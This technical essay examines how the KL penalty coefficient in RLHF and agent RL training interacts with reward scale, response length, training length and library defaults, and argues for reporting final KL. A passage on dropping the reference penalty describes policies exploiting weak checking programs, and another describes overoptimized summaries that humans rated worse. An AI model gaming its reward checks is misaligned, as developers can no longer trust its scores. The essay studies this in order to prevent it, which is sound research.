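Reward scale is a weaker explanation for the results of Ono and colleagues, whose sweep used a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 0.1 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They never divided by the group's standard deviation, so scale could have contributed to the gap. But the three Pythia reward models that Huang and colleagues measured had score spreads within a factor of 1.4 of each other, and a tenfold difference would be unusual. The Qwen runs were also a quarter as long, and the Qwen reward model stayed more accurate during training. Ono and colleagues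 did not report the standard deviation of scores within a prompt, which would have shown how much of the gap was due to scale.

**Training length** can reverse a conclusion. Ono and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues both used AlpacaFarm to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a tuned penalty. Ono and colleagues measured the policy at the end of training and found that its win rate had fallen from 37.8% to 26.9%. Ackermann and colleagues stopped early and found a rise from 20.6% to 27.6%. The two studies also used different judges and reward data, so training length isn't the only possible cause. But in the Pythia experiment, the model, data and β were all the same, and the improvement was still large at the best checkpoint and small at the last.

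Late declines can happen even when a program checks the answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with no penalty. Overall accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.8%, but accuracy on the hardest problems peaked at 15.2% after 250 steps and fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest problems kept rising. Penalizing the size of the policy's gradient instead of its KL prevented the decline. They didn't try a KL penalty on this task. An ablation that was short or tracked only average accuracy would not have shown this decline.

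**Seed variance** is large enough to hide moderate effects. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their 1.5-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm experiment with new supervised fine-tuning, a new reward model and newly tuned coefficients. The tuned KL penalty gave win rates of 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. That 13-point spread is more than twice the 6-point benefit of the penalty in the run shown in the table. If two teams each built their own pipeline and only one used a penalty, the better result would be weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

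The standard deviation is about 7 points, a rough estimate from three runs. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 6-point effect would take more than 20 independent pipelines per setting. Comparing both settings within the same pipeline takes far fewer, because they share a starting model and a reward model.

Seed variation could explain some of the GSM8K differences but probably not others. With the checker, the smaller model's scores had standard deviations of 0.3 and 1.2 points over three seeds, so an 8-point loss is unlikely to be chance. With the judge, the same model gained 3.5 points from the penalty, but its scores varied by 3.8 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it, so that gain could easily be noise. The larger model's recovery from 1.9% to 55.5% came from one run per setting, but ordinary seed variation is unlikely to explain such a large change.

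## What published training recipes disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports both the KL coefficient (β = 0.05) and the final policies' KL divergence from their starting point (14 to 19 nats). Most of the other papers in the table below report only the coefficient. By 2026, some teams were training without a KL penalty. In *Tmax*, for example, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) set β to zero when they trained models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal.

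| Year | Recipe | Task | β | Reward scale | Final KL listed with the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, style | Continuing a passage | Controller | Mean 0, variance 1 | Target of 6 or 10 nats |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | News; Reddit posts | Fixed, 0.1; 0.03 | Mean 0, variance 1 | No |
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Reddit posts | Fixed, 0.05 | Human-written summaries average 0 | 14 to 19 nats |
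| 2021 | *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | Books | Fixed, mostly 0.02 | Human demonstrations average 0 | No |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Instructions | Fixed, 0.02 | Human demonstrations average 0 | No |
| 2026 | GLM-5, as described by Lambert | Agent tasks | No penalty | – | – |
| 2026 | Kimi K3, as described by Lambert | Agent and general tasks | No penalty | – | – |
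| 2026 | Ivison and colleagues | Terminal tasks | 0 | Centered on the group mean | No |

The recipes from 2019 to 2022 all come from OpenAI and optimize a learned reward model. The terminal agents get their reward from programs that check the finished work.

### From a controller to a constant

The paper that introduced KL controllers, by Ziegler and colleagues, used one for its style tasks but used constant coefficients for summarization. OpenAI's next three projects in the table used only constant coefficients. The controller was meant to make runs with different seeds comparable. That matters less to a team that wants one good model and can ask people to rate the candidates, which may be why the later projects didn't use one.

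*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* used a fixed KL coefficient of 0.02, which the developers chose ad hoc. In effect, they adjusted β by hand between runs, whereas an adaptive controller adjusts it between batches. By contrast, they swept the learning rate separately for each model size, though only very roughly for the largest, at 175 billion parameters. The settings omit the KL range they were aiming for, which would be more useful to another team than the coefficient.

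Other developers of chat models also used constants or fixed schedules, but their values varied widely. Bai and colleagues trained Anthropic's 2022 assistant with a β of 0.001, so 100 nats of divergence reduced the reward by only 0.1 units. The Qwen report gives a value of 0.04, and Baichuan 2's coefficient fell from 0.2 to 0.005 during a single run. Adaptive controllers are still used mainly in research that has to keep divergence equal across models, such as the lie-detector experiments by Hollinsworth and colleagues.

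### What a coefficient of 0.05 did

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives a final KL, so the size of its penalty can be calculated. At β = 0.05, the penalty for a policy at 14 to 19 nats was 0.70 to 0.95. If the policy's average score rose by less than that, its penalized reward was lower than the starting model's. Under the reward model's training loss, a difference in score is the log-odds that a person prefers one summary to the other. The reward model therefore predicts that people would prefer a summary that scores 0.95 higher about 72% of the time.

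The summaries were supposed to be under 48 tokens, so 14 to 19 nats is at least 0.29 to 0.40 nats per token. That is a large shift by recent standards. *Pixelis* targets 0.15 nats per token, and Sabbaghi and colleagues allowed about 0.1.

These policies probably stopped drifting before they reached the optimum set by β. If reward scores were normally distributed and the runs had reached that optimum, a final KL of 14 to 19 nats at β = 0.05 would require the scores of summaries of the same post to have a standard deviation of only about 0.3. Huang and colleagues later measured standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.9 for their own reward models on Reddit summaries. Even if half of that variance came from differences between posts, the optimum would be at 185 nats or more. The learning rate and the length of training must then have limited the drift at least as much as β did, so a run with the same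 β but five times as much training would probably not end near 19 nats.

In the same project's sweep against an earlier reward model, one policy drifted about 250 nats. The most heavily optimized policies did worse with human judges even as the reward model's predictions rose.

### Similar coefficients, different constraints

The penalty coefficients in the two Reddit projects, 0.03 in the earlier one and 0.05 in the later one, are not directly comparable because the projects scaled their scores differently. Ziegler and colleagues divided their scores to get a variance of 1, while the 2020 project only shifted its scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. If the 2020 project's scores had a standard deviation of 1.66, which Huang and colleagues found for their smallest reward model, its coefficient of 0.05 would be equivalent to 0.030 on the earlier project's scale.

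The constraints still differed because the two projects measured divergence from different models. The 2020 policies started from a model already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, so a divergence of ten nats could come entirely from improving the summaries. The main summarization policies of Ziegler and colleagues started from a pretrained model that had seen no example summaries, so some of their divergence came from learning to summarize at all.

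Sampling temperature changes the reference too. Ziegler and colleagues built a lower temperature into the starting model by dividing its logits by 0.7 for Reddit posts and by 0.5 for news. If the original model gives two tokens logits of 1 and 0, a policy that picks each half the time has a divergence of 0.12 nats from that model, 0.24 nats from the version at 0.7, and 0.43 nats from the version at 0.5. For this policy, the news coefficient of 0.1 produces about six times the penalty of the Reddit coefficient of 0.03, although the coefficients differ by a factor of 3.3.

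A smaller KL coefficient can produce a larger penalty when responses are longer. InstructGPT used β = 0.02 and the 2020 summarizer used β = 0.05, and both summed the log ratio over the whole response. If each policy drifts by 0.1 nats per token, a 48-token summary is 4.8 nats from the reference, and the penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.24. InstructGPT could write up to 1,000 tokens. With the same drift, a 500-token answer is 50 nats from the reference, and the penalty at β = 0.02 is 1.0, about four times that of the summary.

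Policies in the same paper can share a β and still be trained under different constraints. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports one set of policies trained with PPO alone and another with pretraining gradients mixed in, all at β = 0.02. Training for the second set used eight pretraining examples per generated response, about 2 million examples in total, with the pretraining gradients multiplied by 27.8. The β of 0.02 is therefore only part of the second recipe's regularization.

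### Training without a reference penalty

Developers of reasoning models began dropping the reference penalty before agents became a major focus. According to Lambert, they did this to improve learning. The DAPO paper, which introduced a GRPO variant for long reasoning, argued that such models have to move far from their starting point anyway. DeepSeek-R1, however, kept a KL term, though its reference policy changed during training.

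In 2026 the practice of omitting the KL penalty spread to models that use tools over many steps. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty or reference policy. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. A frozen copy to serve as the reference policy would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. This may or may not have influenced Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, but a penalty on a model this size has to help enough to justify running the copy on every training response.

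The terminal-agent project is the only one of the three with a reported comparison. Lambert, who worked on it, says that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out of the final recipe. The lecture doesn't include the size of either effect, so it's hard to tell whether a team with less tolerance for failed runs should make the same choice.

He gives another reason, based on the source of the instability. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task. The software that generates its responses and the software that trains it compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training code may also have updated the policy by the time a long response is finished. Ivison and colleagues allowed a lag of up to four steps. In their project, instability grew in tasks with more than 10 turns and was absent in those with fewer than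 5.

Small errors add up over such long responses. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities differ by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats per token. Over 65,536 tokens, the longest response the terminal recipe allows, the total difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 nats. The training code's estimate of a response's probability could then easily be off by a factor of 13. A penalty on distance from the original model doesn't correct this error, because the policy that generated the response and the one being trained may be equally far from that model.

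The newer recipes therefore limit the gap between the policy that generates the samples and the policy being trained. The terminal agents use DPPO, which treats each token choice as having two outcomes, the sampled token or any other token. The distance between the policies, called binary total variation, is then the change in the sampled token's probability. If that change exceeds 0.1, the token can drop out of the gradient. The results are the opposite of those in the earlier clipping example, because the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 exceeds the threshold and the rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 does not. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use different tests to limit the gap, and they also mask tokens that fail.

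None of these tests bounds total drift, so something else has to, or the developers have to accept whatever drift occurs. In the terminal recipe, several choices help:

- Training lasts only 500 steps of 256 responses each, or 128,000 responses. InstructGPT's policies wrote twice as many.
- The code samples 32 responses per task. In early experiments, training collapsed less with groups of 32 than with groups of 8 at the same total batch size.
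- The model's final layer runs at higher numerical precision, which narrows the gap between the generating and training software.
- The team saves results every 100 steps and reports the checkpoint with the best score on an easier benchmark, Terminal-Bench Lite, because some of the datasets it compared led to collapse late in training.

The last choice is early stopping based on measured quality, which partly substitutes for a KL penalty. It also slightly inflates the Lite score, since that score is the best of five. The 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was not used in the selection.

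Dropping the reference policy reliably saves memory and time, but the harm it does depends on the reward. Without a penalty for moving away from its starting point, a policy will exploit weaknesses in the checker. Ivison and colleagues had a language model audit the 14,601 tasks they had generated. It judged 76% of the checking programs too weak to enforce a correct solution and found that another 11% of tasks gave away the answer. The team had the same model repair most of these tasks and discarded those it couldn't fix. They did not classify the repaired tasks again, so the number of remaining weak checkers is unknown. "Verifiable" describes how a reward is computed and doesn't guarantee that the check is sound. A team that copies the β of zero should also plan to audit its checkers.

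### Do learned rewards still come with a penalty?

Every recipe in the table with a learned reward has a KL penalty or a controller. So do the recipes for the Qwen and Baichuan 2 chat models and Anthropic's assistant, though Anthropic's penalty coefficient, 0.001, was close to nominal. Recent experiments with learned rewards also use a KL penalty as the normal baseline. Ono and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues each tuned the penalty and found that policies did badly when it was too weak.

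Lambert likewise explains the shift by noting that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, which makes the KL penalty less necessary. By this reasoning, a zero coefficient suits verifiable rewards, but a team that adds a learned reward for tone or helpfulness should restore the penalty, at least for prompts that use that reward.

Kimi K3 may be an exception. *Kimi K3* says that its reinforcement learning covers general tasks, many of which a program can't check. If a model's judgment supplied some of the reward, Moonshot AI trained on a learned reward with no reference policy. A short training stage, a judge retrained along the way, or a strict choice of checkpoint could each have prevented overoptimization. One large model is not enough evidence for dropping the KL penalty with an ordinary reward model.

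A run that mixes learned rewards with other kinds can apply the KL penalty only to prompts with a learned reward, provided the code keeps a reference policy available for them. Developers who report "a β of 0.01" for such a run should say which prompts it covers, because the average KL over the whole batch includes drift on both penalized and unpenalized prompts.

### Library defaults

Many β values in papers are probably software defaults. These defaults have changed along with practice, but not at the same pace.

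Hugging Face's TRL once included the 2019 controller. According to Lambert, version 0.11.4 still had it, and the developers deleted it when they rewrote the library. Someone moving an old project to a current version therefore has to choose a fixed β. The last stable β from an old log is a better choice than the controller's starting value, which can change the run considerably. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, fixing β at the original starting value of 0.15 puts the optimum at a KL of 22 nats, far above the controller's target of 6.

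open-instruct, the training library from the Allen Institute for AI, has a static β of 0.05 and applies it in the loss. Its own developers don't always use it. The terminal agents were trained with a version of open-instruct at β = 0, and so was the OLMo 2 run that Lambert uses as his example of a healthy KL curve. A newcomer who keeps the default because the experts chose it would be training with a penalty that the experts switched off.

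Many recipes use a KL coefficient of 0.05. The 2020 summarizer used it, and so did Huang and colleagues for Reddit summaries in 2024. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) then adopted it as the default that Huang and colleagues had suggested. The value may originally have been reasonable for 48-token summaries scored in log-odds. In open-instruct, however, it multiplies a term in the loss, alongside advantages on a different scale, so its repeated use is not evidence that 0.05 is right in general.

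*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method that retrains the reward model as the policy changes and then measures KL from the previous round's policy, which weakens the penalty. To check whether the weaker penalty explained the whole benefit, the researchers tuned β for ordinary PPO. Tuning improved PPO, but it still performed worse than the new method. The paper discloses that the new method's β was left at the default of 0.05 because the researchers lacked the computing power to tune it. This makes the comparison more convincing, because the default handicapped their own method and not the baseline. If they had tuned only their own method, readers could not have separated its advantage from the effect of a bad baseline setting.

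The documentation for nano-verl, a fork of verl, gives a default coefficient of 0.001. *Target Policy Optimization* used verl for its language-model experiments and set the coefficient to 0.001 on grade-school math, both for its own method and for GRPO. Its controlled experiments used 0.04. The smaller value may have been chosen deliberately or simply left at verl's default. With a 0/1 reward, choosing 0.001 over 0.04 makes little difference to the optimal policy, as the earlier table shows, but it can still affect how quickly training reaches that policy.

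A default can be a sensible place to start, but comparing two methods only at the default tests them at one arbitrary setting, and one may do better only because the default suits it. Researchers can easily state that they used the library's default and did not tune it, which helps readers judge how much to trust the comparison.

### What a report has to state

A reader can interpret a published β only with some other facts about the run:

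- Which model the code uses as the reference, how the developers trained it, and every point at which they replaced it.
- Whether the KL term is in the reward or the loss, which estimator it uses, and whether it adds up or averages over tokens.
- The standard deviation of the reward among responses to the same prompt, after any normalization.
- The sampling temperature, and whether the log-probabilities include it.
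- The average response length at the start and end of training.
- The number of updates, the responses in each, and the learning-rate schedule.
- Whatever else holds the policy back, such as clipping, masking, pretraining gradients or the choice of checkpoint.
- How the developers chose β, including the values they tried. If they kept a default, the library and its version.
- The final KL for each seed, per response and per token, on held-out prompts.

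InstructGPT's training appendix covers much of this list. It gives the reference model, β, the sampling temperature, the clipping range, the batch size, the number of responses and the weight on the pretraining gradients, and it describes the averaging of the policy's weights. A reader can reproduce these settings but can't tell how strong the penalty was in practice, because the appendix leaves out the spread of the reward and the final KL.

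If a published recipe has room for only one addition, it should be the final KL, together with the average response length. The final KL is a result of the run, so it already reflects the reward scale, the learning rate and the length of training. Other teams can compare it with their own logs, even if they use a different algorithm, and can see from it whether a β of 0.02 was a firm constraint or had almost no effect.

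This applies equally to recipes with no penalty, although their developers have less reason to measure divergence. They don't need a reference policy during training, but they can compare the finished model with the starting model on about a thousand responses, using a tiny fraction of the compute that training required. Published divergence figures for GLM-5, Kimi K3 and the terminal agents would show whether unpenalized runs stay close to their starting points, as Lambert suggests reinforcement learning tends to, or diverge by hundreds of nats without obvious harm.

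Much less is publicly known about closed models. In 2022 OpenAI published the coefficients behind models that its customers were already using. Lambert's examples of practice in 2026 are GLM-5, Kimi K3 and his own institute's work, all from developers who publish their recipes. The shift away from reference penalties is therefore documented only for those developers. A closed laboratory might have dropped the penalty for the same reasons, or might have kept it because more of its training relies on learned rewards. An outsider would need to know which stages use a learned reward, whether each has a reference policy, and how far the final model moved from that policy. A laboratory could disclose all three without revealing its data or reward models.
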